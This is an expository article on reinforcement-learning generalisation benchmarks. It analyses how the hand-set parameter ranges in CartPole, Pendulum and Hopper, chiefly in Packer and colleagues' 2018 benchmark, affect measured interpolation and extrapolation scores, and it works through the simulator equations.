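# Hand-Set Parameter Ranges in Reinforcement-Learning Benchmarks and the Measured Difficulty of Generalisation

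## Control tasks, simulator parameters and what generalisation means here

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are standard tasks with standard scoring, and many of the best known are small physics simulations. In one, a cart has to keep a pole upright; in others, a pendulum has to swing up and stay up, or a one-legged robot has to hop forward. Each simulation contains physical constants, such as the length of the pole or the friction in a joint, and for a long time researchers usually kept these the same in training and testing. Benchmarks for generalisation vary them, and how well a trained program appears to generalise depends a good deal on which constants the designers choose to vary and by how much.

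The learning program is the *agent*. At each time step it receives the *state*, a list of numbers describing the situation, and picks an *action*. The simulator then computes the next state and gives the agent a reward. The agent's rule for turning states into actions is its *policy*, now usually a neural network. An *episode* runs from one reset of the simulator until the task ends. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide to Gymnasium, the open-source library that includes all three tasks, compares a reset to starting a new game. The sum of rewards over an episode is the *return*, and learning means adjusting the policy to increase the average return.

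The mathematical form of such a task is a Markov decision process. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$M = (S, A, p, r, \gamma, \rho_0, T).$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states and $T$ is the maximum number of steps. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

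$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T\right],$$

the average discounted total of the rewards, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$.

Nearly everything physical about a task is part of $p$. Lengthening the pole, for example, changes $p$ but leaves the sets of states and actions the same.

### CartPole, Pendulum and Hopper

CartPole is based on a control problem that Barto, Sutton and Anderson posed in 1983. A pole stands on a free hinge on top of a cart that runs along a frictionless track. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, *Cart Pole*, the observation consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent can push the cart left or right, always with the same force, and earns 1 point per step. The episode ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical, when the cart moves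 more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in the older version of the task).

Pendulum is a rod that pivots about a fixed end. The agent observes the cosine and sine of the rod's angle and its angular velocity, and applies a torque between −2 and 2. The maximum torque is too weak to lift the standard rod directly from the horizontal, so a good policy has to build up a swing. The reward formula in the Farama Foundation's *Pendulum* is $-(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\dot\theta^2 + 0.001\,\tau^2)$, where $\theta$ is the angle from upright and $\tau$ is the torque. The reward for a step is 0 when the rod is upright and at rest with no torque applied, and the lowest possible reward is about −16.3. Every episode starts at a random angle and lasts 200 steps, whatever the agent does.

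Hopper is a two-dimensional, one-legged figure with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a foot. Its policy sets three torques, one for each joint, from eleven observed numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the three joint angles, and six velocities. In the version that the Farama Foundation's *Hopper* describes, the agent earns 1 point for every step it stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode stops if the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. Otherwise it runs for 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds, or eight seconds of simulated time.

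The standard releases fix the physical constants. Packer and colleagues give the CartPole defaults as a push force of 10, a length of 0.5 and a pole mass of 0.1, and the Pendulum defaults as a length and a mass of 1. For Hopper they used a different implementation, from OpenAI's Roboschool library, with defaults of 0.75 for motor power, 1,000 for torso density and 0.8 for joint friction. A *setting* assigns a value to every constant that may vary, and the *default setting* uses the shipped values.

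None of the three observation lists includes any of these constants. CartPole's agent observes the pole's angle but not its length. This isn't a problem while the constants are fixed, because the policy can learn the right response to a pole with length set to 0.5. Once they vary, a policy that uses only the current state, called a *context-blind* policy, cannot distinguish a long pole from a short one.

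### A family of decision problems

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, supplied a formal object for problems of this kind, though they had websites in mind. How a visitor moves through a site depends on age, location, device and so on, and none of these changes during the visit. They called such fixed background variables the context. A contextual Markov decision process is a tuple $(C, S, A, \mathcal{M})$, where $C$ is the set of contexts and $\mathcal{M}$ assigns to each context $c$ an ordinary decision process

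$$\mathcal{M}(c) = (S, A, p^c, r^c, \pi_0^c)$$

with its own transition probabilities, rewards and starting distribution ($\pi_0^c$ plays the part of $\rho_0$ above). All the members of the family share the same states and actions. For a simulated robot the context is just the setting. With force, length and mass free to vary, default CartPole is $\mathcal{M}(10,\ 0.5,\ 0.1)$, and a longer pole gives another member of the family.

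One could instead append the context to the state. Hallak and colleagues thought this a poor model because the context never changes within an episode, so the enlarged state space splits into disconnected parts. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) does append the context, and requires it to stay constant within an episode. This makes it possible to specify precisely whether the policy observes the context. *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (2017) extends the idea of a context to continuous values, such as pole lengths.

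A more important difference concerns probability. Hallak and colleagues let the environment pick each episode's context at random, adversarially or in any other way, and deliberately assumed no distribution. A benchmark cannot be so relaxed, because it has to report an average. Kirk and colleagues therefore build a context distribution $p(c)$ into the definition and score a policy by its expected return over it:

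$$R(\pi, \mathcal{M}) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[R(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c)\right].$$

Turning CartPole into a test of generalisation requires choosing which parameters vary, over what ranges, and with what probabilities. Designers have made each of these choices differently. Packer and colleagues vary force, pole length and pole mass in CartPole. The CartPole in MTEnv, a library for training one agent on many tasks, also varies gravity and the mass of the cart. Its code multiplies hand-set amounts by a task variable and adds them to the defaults, so a variable of 1 or −1 changes the pole's length to 0.8 or 0.2 and its mass to 0.19 or 0.01. The push force is instead 10 times its variable, so a negative value would reverse the push. For Hopper, the *Continuous Mujoco Modified OpenAI Gym Environments* change only gravity, in four preset steps from half to one and a half times normal, while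 Packer and colleagues change power, density and friction but not gravity.

The ranges differ even for the same task and parameter. Packer and colleagues' moderate range for Pendulum's length is 0.75 to 1.25, with the default of 1 in the middle. In one experiment, *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) drew lengths from 1 to 2.2, so almost every rod was longer than the default. It leaves the choice of varying parameters to the designer, with the loose constraint that a change must not defeat the purpose of the task, as negative gravity would by sending the body off into the sky.

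A hypothetical example shows how the choice of parameter range and sampling distribution can change a policy's measured success rate. Suppose a policy balances every pole longer than 0.35 and drops every shorter one. On lengths drawn uniformly between 0.25 and 0.75, it succeeds 80% of the time. The same policy scores 90% if the range is extended upwards to 1.25, and 57% if it is extended downwards to 0.05. If the original range is kept but lengths are drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which favours short poles, it scores 69%.

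### Zero-shot tests, inside and outside the training range

Generalisation here nearly always means *zero-shot* generalisation. The agent trains on settings drawn from a *training distribution* and is then tested, without further learning, on settings drawn from a *test distribution*. Kirk and colleagues exclude both extra training in the test environments and any data from them, but they allow a policy with memory. Such a policy may detect during an episode that the pole is heavy and adjust, provided it starts the next episode from scratch.

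A test measures *interpolation* if its settings come from within the training ranges and *extrapolation* if they lie outside. For an agent trained on pole lengths from 0.25 to 0.75, a pole of 0.6 is interpolation and a pole of 0.9 is extrapolation. With several parameters, each can fall inside or outside its training range separately, and Kirk and colleagues expect a test to get harder as more of them fall outside.

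The distinction needs parameters that the designer can set directly. Many generalisation benchmarks lack them because a program builds each game level from a random seed, and seed 5,000 is no further from seed 200 than seed 201 is. Of the 55 environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 vary the states an episode can start from and only 19 vary the dynamics. Their explanation is that rearranging objects takes less engineering than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

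Five learning algorithms recur in this literature.

- A2C (advantage actor-critic) trains one network to predict future reward and another to choose actions, using the first to improve the second.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) improves the policy in cautious steps, limiting how far each update can move it from the version that gathered the data.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) reuses stored experience and adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random, which encourages exploration.
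- EPOpt (ensemble policy optimisation) aims at robustness: it plays episodes in many settings and then learns only from the ones that went worst, in Packer and colleagues' experiments the worst tenth.
- RL² aims at adaptation, through a network with memory that takes in past actions and rewards along with the state and so has the means to infer the setting it is in.

The first three are general-purpose methods, and EPOpt and RL² are built on top of such methods. The test of RL² was not quite zero-shot by Kirk and colleagues' definition. Packer and colleagues gave it two episodes in each test setting and scored the second. Its network weights did not change, but its memory already held data from the first episode.

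### From evaluation overfitting to the benchmarks of 2018

The complaint about testing on the training environment is older than deep reinforcement learning. In a workshop paper, *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues objected that many results rested on a very small set of environments and on the best parameters found by ad hoc tuning. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) made the full argument in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, which defines evaluation overfitting as doing well in a test without doing well in the target distribution, the range of conditions the test is supposed to represent. Their extreme example is Mountain Car, a benchmark in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Its best policy is well known, so an "algorithm" that plays that policy from the first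 step and learns nothing will outscore every algorithm that learns.

Whiteson and colleagues worried that honest researchers partly tailor their methods to a benchmark by accident. In supervised learning the data are limited, so a designer stays uncertain about what the test will contain. In reinforcement learning the designer can run the simulator without limit, trying out learning rates and state representations until little about the test remains unknown. An improved score may then reflect a better learning algorithm or only the designer's greater knowledge of the benchmark, and testing in a single environment can't distinguish the two.

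They proposed to replace the single environment with a *generalized environment* $G = \langle \Theta, \mu \rangle$, a set of environments $\Theta$ with a probability distribution $\mu$ over it. Apart from the notation, this is a contextual decision process with a distribution over contexts, proposed four years before the work of Hallak and colleagues. Their example is a helicopter-hovering task from the Reinforcement Learning Competitions, where the wind differed from trial to trial and the agent did not know it in advance. Publishing $G$ lets groups compare results over the years, but it also lets designers tailor their agents to it. Keeping $G$ secret prevents that but requires a trusted referee, which is practical for a competition and hardly anywhere else.

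Whiteson and colleagues address how wide $\Theta$ should be by distinguishing fitting from overfitting. They define fitting as specialising an agent to the target distribution, which they consider always desirable, and overfitting as specialising it to the test at the expense of performance on the target. The distinction is sound, but it presupposes that somebody knows the target, and their own demonstration did not have one. They randomised three classic tasks, partly by rescaling and distorting the observations, tuned 3,024 configurations of each type of agent on 25 sampled environments, and tested the best ones on 100 new environments. An agent that adjusted itself to the range of the observations clearly beat one with a fixed range wide enough for every environment, and roughly matched one that received the correct range in advance. They acknowledged that the distribution reflected no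 real-world uncertainty and that they had designed it to favour the adaptive agent. That is reasonable for a proof of concept, but it means that a hand-made distribution decided the outcome of one of the earliest experiments of this type.

"Generalisation" also meant something different in that experiment. Whiteson and colleagues' agents kept learning in each test environment for 70,000 time steps, and the experiment tested the learning algorithm. In the later zero-shot benchmarks, agents finish learning before the test begins.

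*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), first circulated in 2018, still described training and testing on the same environments as customary. By then several groups were working on the problem. Nichol and colleagues split the levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games into training and test sets, but allowed a million steps of practice on the test levels. Farebrother and colleagues used the alternative game modes of Atari titles, and Justesen and colleagues used generated game levels of varying difficulty. Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun, a platform game with an effectively unlimited supply of generated levels. They trained agents on sets of different sizes, then tested them on unseen levels with no practice. The agents overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and the gap between training and test scores was still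 noticeable at 16,000.

CoinRun's training and test levels come from the same generator, so no one had to set ranges for them. In the same year, Packer and colleagues varied physical constants instead. They drew new values at every reset of CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper and three other control tasks, from ranges they chose by hand.

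## The 2018 benchmark that set its ranges by hand

Packer and colleagues wanted to give research on generalisation a shared set of tasks, one way of scoring them, and baseline results. Until then, each group had mostly tested its ideas on its own task variations. One moved the paddle and obstacles in the Atari game Breakout, another altered the bodies of simulated robots, and a third changed the goal's location in a maze, so nobody could compare scores across papers.

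The 2018 benchmark uses six tasks that researchers already knew: CartPole, Pendulum, Hopper, Mountain Car, Acrobot and HalfCheetah. In Acrobot, two linked rods hang from a bar, and a motor at the joint between them has to swing the free end above the bar. HalfCheetah is a two-legged figure that runs using six motorised joints. The benchmark modifies each simulation so that two or three physical parameters can vary, which changes how the bodies move but not how rewards are assigned.

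### Three versions of each task

In the Deterministic version, D, the parameters keep their default values and a reset changes only the starting state. In the Random version, R, the simulator draws a new value for every parameter at each reset, uniformly from an interval that contains the default. The Extreme version, E, also draws new values at each reset, but from two intervals, one directly below the R interval and one directly above it. The draws for different parameters are independent.

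With $d$ parameters, the settings in R therefore fill a $d$-dimensional box. E consists of $2^d$ smaller boxes at the corners of that box, because every parameter in E is extreme and each can be extreme in two directions. Pendulum has two parameters and so four such boxes, while CartPole and Hopper have three parameters and eight boxes each. A setting with one extreme value and two moderate ones belongs to neither R nor E.

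The 2019 revision of the paper explains what the versions stand for. D is the single fixed environment of ordinary reinforcement-learning research. R represents the conditions in which a developer could sensibly collect training data, and E the edge cases that are missing from training but that a deployed system must handle anyway. This interpretation does not settle where R should stop for a particular pole or robot leg. Packer and colleagues settled that by hand, widening the ranges with an eye to how badly a policy trained on D would do. For the three tasks that matter most here, they arrived at these values:

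| Task | Parameter | D | R | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Push force | 10 | 5 to 15 | 1 to 5, or 15 to 20 |
| CartPole | Pole length | 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.25, or 0.75 to 1.0 |
| CartPole | Pole mass | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.05, or 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Pendulum | Length | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75, or 1.25 to 1.5 |
| Pendulum | Mass | 1 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.75, or 1.25 to 1.5 |
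| Hopper | Motor power | 0.75 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.60, or 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Hopper | Torso density | 1,000 | 750 to 1,250 | 500 to 750, or 1,250 to 1,500 |
| Hopper | Joint friction | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.2 to 0.5, or 1.1 to 1.4 |

The ranges differ greatly in width. Pendulum's length and mass vary by up to 25% above or below the default in R, and by up to 50% in E. Hopper's motor power varies by only 20% in R. CartPole's pole mass runs from half to five times the default in R, and from a tenth to ten times the default in E.

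Uniform sampling also favours heavy poles in CartPole because the mass intervals are lopsided. The default mass of 0.1 sits near the bottom of the R interval, so 89% of draws produce a pole heavier than the standard one. In E, the light interval is 0.04 wide and the heavy one 0.5 wide, so a uniform draw over the two together gives a heavy pole 93% of the time. The one example of a difficult CartPole that Packer and colleagues mention has a very light and very long pole. A draw from E lands in the upper length interval 56% of the time and in the lower mass interval 7% of the time, so that combination comes up in only about 4% of E episodes.

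### Training, tuning and testing

Each agent trained on one version and was tested on all three, giving nine training-testing pairs for every algorithm and task. The pair DR means training on D and testing on R. Training lasted 15,000 episodes and each test 1,000 episodes, with no further learning. In R and E every test episode has its own setting, so a success rate is an average over 1,000 different poles or robots.

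The training budget was set in episodes, so agents could get different amounts of experience. Every Pendulum episode lasts 200 steps, so each Pendulum agent trained for exactly 3 million steps. A CartPole agent trained for at most 3 million steps and a Hopper agent for at most 15 million, since a Hopper episode can run for 1,000 steps but stops at a fall. A hopper that falls after 50 steps collects a twentieth of the data collected by one that hops to the end. Agents that learn slowly at first, or that train in settings where falling is easy, therefore get less practice.

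Packer and colleagues tried two kinds of network. The feed-forward one has two hidden layers of 64 units and receives only the current state, so its policy is context-blind. The recurrent one carries a memory from step to step. PPO with the recurrent network failed to learn even the default version of most tasks. The results below come from the feed-forward network unless noted otherwise.

Learning algorithms have their own settings, called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the network. For every algorithm and every version of every task, the researchers searched a grid of hyperparameters and kept the combination with the highest success rate on the version used for training. They repeated the search five times with new random seeds, for a total of 49,410 experiments across all algorithms, tasks and test versions. The grid was larger for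 A2C, which had 36 combinations for each network (three learning rates, three batch sizes, and four weights on a term that encourages exploration), than for PPO, which had nine. All other hyperparameters, including the discount factor, stayed at the defaults of OpenAI Baselines, the code library that supplied both algorithms.

Choosing hyperparameters this way is useful because an agent trained on D gets no help from R or E during tuning. On easy tasks, however, if several combinations reach 100% on D, the rule doesn't favour the one that performs best when the pole changes.

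### What counted as success, and the three scores

The main measure was the success rate, the percentage of test episodes in which the agent reached a stated goal. In CartPole, the agent had to balance the pole for at least 195 of the 200 steps. In Pendulum, it had to keep the rod within $\pi/3$ radians (60 degrees) of vertical throughout the last 100 of the 200 steps, which left the first 100 for swinging it up. Hopper and HalfCheetah had to cover 20 metres. Their episodes end after 1,000 steps, so even a hopper that never falls fails if it averages less than 2 centimetres a step.

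The CartPole goal came from the task's documentation at the time. EnvPool's *Classic Control* page still lists 195 as the reward threshold for the older, 200-step version. In the current 500-step version, an agent could meet the 2018 goal even if it dropped the pole before the halfway point.

Packer and colleagues had good reasons for preferring success rates to average returns. Different implementations of the same robot use different reward formulas, hidden in their code. A heavier torso also changes how much energy a Hopper spends, and so changes its return, but the goal of covering 20 metres stays the same. However, a yes-or-no goal doesn't record near misses, so a Hopper that covers 19 metres scores the same as one that topples at once.

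From the nine success rates they derived three scores:

$$\text{Default} = DD, \qquad \text{Interpolation} = RR, \qquad \text{Extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{DR \cdot DE \cdot RE}.$$

Default is the usual way of reporting results, with training and testing on the same fixed task. Interpolation is the success rate of an agent trained on R and tested on new draws from R. Extrapolation combines the three pairs that the paper describes as having test settings different from the training settings. RD, ED, ER and EE are not used in any of the scores. The paper notes in a footnote that, surprisingly, RD was sometimes higher than DD, meaning that training on varied versions sometimes produced a better policy for the standard task than training on the standard task itself.

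The geometric mean penalises low values heavily. Success rates of 90%, 60% and 10% have an ordinary mean of 53% but a geometric mean of 38%, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. Two of the three success rates, DR and DE, come from an agent trained only on D. DR counts as extrapolation even though the R box surrounds the default, because that agent has met only one setting. A low Extrapolation score can therefore result from training on a single setting (DR and DE) or from testing far outside a broad training range (RE), and the cause can't be identified from the combined number.

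### A2C and PPO on the three tasks

The table gives the means and standard deviations over the five runs, in percent.

| Task | Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | A2C | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 93.6 ± 9.3 |
| CartPole | PPO | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 86.2 ± 12.6 |
| Pendulum | A2C | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 90.3 ± 3.1 |
| Pendulum | PPO | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 31.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
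| Hopper | A2C | 15.5 ± 7.6 | 11.0 ± 7.0 | 1.6 ± 2.8 |
| Hopper | PPO | 85.5 ± 7.0 | 39.7 ± 16.7 | 10.4 ± 6.8 |

On CartPole, both algorithms scored 100 on Interpolation with no spread, so neither dropped a pole in 5,000 test episodes on R. A context-blind policy was enough for every combination of force, length and mass tested, including poles near five times the standard mass. The Extrapolation scores are lower, but the gap between A2C and PPO is about one standard error over five runs, which is too small to rank them.

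The Extrapolation score also implies a minimum for each of the three success rates it combines. The score is their geometric mean and no rate can exceed 100%, so A2C's score of 93.6% means each rate was at least $0.936^3$, or 82%. A2C agents trained only with the default pole therefore succeeded, on average, in at least 82% of E episodes. For PPO the same calculation gives 64%. These minimums are high for ranges meant to make a policy trained on D fail in E.

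A2C does about as well on Pendulum. Its success rate on R is nearly perfect and its Extrapolation score implies at least 74% on each of the three pairs. Packer and colleagues also mapped the rewards of the A2C policy that trained on D across the whole plane of lengths and masses, and found it struggling more in E than in R, as one would expect. (On Mountain Car the order was the other way round, because many of the extreme settings there are easy.)

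PPO did not control the default rod in any test episode across the five runs. When trained on R, it averaged 31.8%, with a standard deviation larger than the mean, which indicates that some runs learned a good deal and others almost nothing. Its Extrapolation score of zero is not evidence about generalisation, because an agent that cannot swing up the standard rod will very likely fail on the altered ones too, and the score is zero whenever DR or DE is zero, whatever happened in RE. PPO can learn Pendulum, as it reached 73.3% on the default task with the recurrent network.

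On Hopper the ranking of the two algorithms reverses. A2C succeeded in only 15.5% of default episodes, so it had little skill to carry over to other settings, and its 1.6% in Extrapolation means little. PPO hopped the 20 metres in 85.5% of default episodes, but in only 39.7% for Interpolation and 10.4% for Extrapolation. This is the only one of the table's six rows in which an agent plainly mastered the default task and then lost most of its success on the varied versions.

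The drop from 85.5% to 39.7% compares two different agents, one trained on D and one trained on R. The second had to learn a much more varied task in the same number of episodes, and it may have learned it less completely. In videos of HalfCheetah, which has the same goal and the same three parameters, agents trained on R or E leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer strides, which made them slower but harder to tip over. If PPO's Hopper agent also learned a slower, more stable gait, it may have failed some episodes on R because it did not cover 20 metres in time. The success rate does not separate these failures from falls.

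The averages over all six tasks hide nearly all of this. A2C and PPO have almost the same Default average, 78.14% and 78.22%, but A2C falls short mainly on Hopper and PPO mainly on Pendulum. In Extrapolation, A2C leads by 63.7% to 48.4%. Pendulum, where A2C scores 90.3 and PPO scores zero, accounts for 15.0 of those 15.4 points. The largest apparent difference in generalisation between the two therefore comes almost entirely from PPO's failure to learn Pendulum at the task's default setting.

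Both algorithms extrapolate on CartPole, but PPO cannot on Hopper. Packer and colleagues concluded from this contrast that their choices of environments and ranges "lead to a variety of difficulty in generalization". They presented this as a strength of the benchmark, and a testbed on which everything was easy or everything impossible would be of little use. But if those choices produce the difficulty, then PPO's score of 10.4% on Hopper depends on the intervals in the range table as well as on the algorithm and the task, and narrower or wider intervals would have given a different score. These results cannot separate the effect of the tasks from that of the ranges, because each task has only one R and one E.

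### The same numbers eight years later

The successes in this table are more informative today than the failures. If a context-blind policy balances every pole that the simulator draws from R, then such a policy can handle the settings in R, and later algorithms don't change that. A failure is evidence only about the algorithm, hyperparameters and amount of training used, all of which have changed since 2018.

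The 2018 benchmark's grid of nine combinations was too small to explain PPO's zero on Pendulum. The grid never varied the discount factor, and the fixed value may or may not have been the cause. *LExCI* (2023), which presents a framework for reinforcement learning with embedded systems, lists PPO hyperparameters for the same task, based on ready-tuned ones from the RLlib library. Its discount factor is 0.95, which makes rewards more than a few dozen steps ahead nearly irrelevant. By comparison, *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers 625 combinations of four PPO hyperparameters in a sweep of 200 runs, on five simulated bodies that include Hopper.

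Training budgets have grown even faster. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) reports training each PPO policy for a simulated four-legged walking robot for 85 million steps, by which point the learning curves had flattened. *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) reports 300 million steps in about an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. A Hopper agent in 2018 could train for at most 15 million steps, which would take less than five minutes at that speed. This conversion is rough because the robots and simulators differ, but *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) also reports training most of a standard suite of small control tasks in under ten minutes each on one graphics processor. Checking whether PPO's 39.7% on R would hold after twenty times as much training would now take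 little compute. Until someone does, the figure applies only to Hopper after 15,000 episodes.

The 2018 protocol is still in use. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) separates test settings inside the training ranges from those outside them, and takes both from a list of ranges specific to each task. It differs from the 2018 benchmark by reporting average returns and by training on 20 settings drawn once, instead of drawing a new setting at every reset.

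Measuring returns instead of success rates can by itself change how difficult generalisation appears. In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), which varies gravity, length and mass in Pendulum, policies that receive the setting or estimate it earn markedly higher returns than context-blind ones. In 2018, A2C's context-blind policy had succeeded on 99.9% of the rods in R. The two findings are compatible because the variations differ and because a return reflects every wobble and every unit of torque, whereas the 2018 goal allowed the rod to lean as far as 60 degrees.

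## Why some parameter changes matter and others do not

In the 2018 benchmark, the ranges for the mass of CartPole's pole are far wider than those for the length of Pendulum's rod. The width of a range is a poor guide to difficulty, because a parameter affects the task only through the equations the simulator uses to compute the next state. For Pendulum, CartPole and MountainCar, those equations are short enough to work through by hand.

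### Pendulum and the strength of its motor

OpenAI's Gym, the library that later became Gymnasium, updates the rod's angular velocity at every step by the rule

$$\dot\theta_{\text{new}} = \dot\theta + \left(\frac{3g}{2l}\sin\theta + \frac{3}{ml^2}\,\tau\right)\Delta t.$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $g$ is gravity, $l$ and $m$ are the rod's length and mass, $\tau$ is the motor's torque, and $\Delta t$ is the time step of 0.05 seconds. The first term in the bracket is gravity pulling the rod over, and the second is the motor's effect. The older version's code, reproduced in *OpenAI Pendulum-v0*, has the same physics, except that it limits the rod's speed after moving the rod instead of before.

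The rod stays still when the two terms cancel, so holding it at angle $\theta$ takes a torque of

$$\frac{mgl}{2}\sin\theta.$$

The required torque is largest when the rod is horizontal, where it equals $mgl/2$. The Farama Foundation gives a default gravity of 10 and a torque limit of 2. Packer and colleagues vary only length and mass, and their defaults of 1 and 1 are Gym's, so the other two constants should carry over to the benchmark. The default rod then needs a torque of 5 at the horizontal, and the motor can hold it only within 24 degrees of vertical. A motor with a limit of 2 can lift a rod straight up, without swinging it, if $5ml \le 2$, or

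$$ml \le 0.4.$$

The rod can be raised without swinging when $ml$ is 0.4 or less. R contains no such rod, since its shortest and lightest has $ml = 0.75 \times 0.75 = 0.56$. In E, length and mass are each drawn from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 1.25 to 1.5, with equal probability. Both are low in a quarter of draws, and $ml$ is 0.4 or less in 58% of those. About 15% of E episodes therefore need no swing, which makes them easier than any episode in D or R.

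Another quarter of E consists of long, heavy rods. The longest and heaviest has $ml = 2.25$ and needs a torque of more than 11 to hold it horizontal, so the motor can hold it only within 10 degrees of vertical. If the motor always pushes in the direction of motion, the default rod gets from hanging at rest to upright in three swings and under three seconds. The longest, heaviest rod needs six swings, and the first five take about five and a half seconds. The benchmark's goal allows 100 steps, or five seconds, for the whole manoeuvre. An episode that starts with this rod hanging almost still will probably fail whatever the policy does, though such starts are rare because the starting angle is random.

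In the remaining half of E, the rod is either long and light or short and heavy. There $ml$ lies between 0.63 and 1.13, within R's range of 0.56 to 1.56, so these settings require ordinary torque even though both parameters are extreme.

A rod that is easy to lift can still move erratically under a policy trained on the default rod. The second term in the rule contains $1/(ml^2)$, so with length and mass both at 0.5 the same torque accelerates the rod eight times as strongly. A policy that makes gentle corrections to the default rod will jerk the lighter, shorter rod back and forth. This lowers the policy's return, but the policy may still reach the 2018 goal.

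### One feature at a time: the CARL sweep

Benjamins and colleagues measured these effects directly on a trained agent in *Contextualize Me*, which introduced CARL (Context-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning), a library that lets users change the physical constants of established tasks as "context features". It covers classic control tasks and simulated robots, with features such as ground friction that imitates grass, concrete or ice. Users specify the distribution of each feature for training and testing, so they can find how far from the training settings performance starts to drop.

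For CartPole, the CARL library accepts pole lengths from 0.05 to 5 and push forces from 1 to 100, according to its documentation. These limits are wide, extending a factor of ten on each side of the default, and the experimenter still has to choose a sensible test range within them.

In the Pendulum experiment, Benjamins and colleagues trained an agent on the default setting and then tested it while scaling one feature at a time from 0.1 to 2.2 times its default. Changing the starting angle or speed did not hurt the agent's performance, but changing gravity, length, the time step or the limit on the rod's speed did, in some cases abruptly.

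Changes to the starting angle and starting speed are harmless, as one would expect. Default episodes already start at any angle, and a rod in mid-swing moves much faster than any scaled starting speed, so the agent had already seen almost all of these states in training. The other four features change how the rod responds, and the update rule suggests where the difficulty should come from.

- **Gravity.** At 0.4 times the default or less, the motor can lift the rod directly. At 2.2 times, the horizontal rod needs a torque of 11.
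- **Length.** A longer rod is harder to lift, in the same proportion as with gravity. At a tenth of the default length, one step of full torque would change the rod's speed by 30 radians per second, against 0.3 for the default rod and a speed limit of 8.
- **Time step.** An episode of 200 steps lasts ten seconds by default. At a tenth of the time step it lasts one second, too short for the three swings from the bottom. At 2.2 times, a rod moving at top speed turns 50 degrees between one action and the next.
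- **Speed limit.** The default rod has to pass the bottom at 7.7 radians per second to coast to the top, only just below the limit of 8. With full torque on the way up it can manage with less, but not with less than about 5.2.

A smooth change in a constant can produce a sudden collapse. Once the speed limit falls below about 65% of its default, no policy can bring the rod up from the bottom, so an agent fails regardless of what it learned. The speed limit is a line of code that keeps the simulation tidy, not a physical property of the rod, so a designer who treated the task as ordinary mechanics might not think to look at it.

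### CartPole: how fast the pole falls

CartPole's equations have more terms, but near upright they reduce to something simple. Gym computes the pole's angular acceleration as

$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g\sin\theta - \cos\theta\,\dfrac{F + ml\,\dot\theta^2\sin\theta}{M}}{l\left(\dfrac43 - \dfrac{m\cos^2\theta}{M}\right)}.$$

$F$ is the push, $m$ the mass of the pole and $M = 1 + m$ the mass of cart and pole together. The parameter called length, $l$, is half the length of the pole, as a comment in the source code notes. For small angles, $\sin\theta$ is close to $\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ close to 1, and the term with $\dot\theta^2$ is negligible, which leaves

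$$\ddot\theta \approx \lambda^2\left(\theta - \frac{F}{Mg}\right), \qquad \lambda = \sqrt{\frac{g}{l\left(\frac43 - \frac{m}{M}\right)}}.$$

Two numbers describe the difficulty. The first is the rate $\lambda$, which determines how fast a lean grows if the agent does nothing useful. Once the pole is falling, the lean doubles every $0.69/\lambda$ seconds. The second is the largest lean from which a steady push can bring back a pole that is momentarily at rest, which in the full equation is the angle whose tangent is $F/(Mg)$. Changing the pole's length affects only the rate, while changing the strength of the push affects only the largest recoverable lean.

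The table gives both numbers for six poles, with the default gravity of 9.8, the default push of 10 and a time step of 0.02 seconds.

| Pole | Length | Mass | Lean doubles every | Largest correctable lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8.7 steps | 43° |
| Shortest and heaviest in R | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.5 steps | 34° |
| Longest and lightest in E | 1.0 | 0.01 | 12.7 steps | 45° |
| Longest and heaviest in E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10.1 steps | 27° |
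| Shortest and lightest in E | 0.05 | 0.01 | 2.8 steps | 45° |
| Shortest and heaviest in E | 0.05 | 1.0 | 2.3 steps | 27° |

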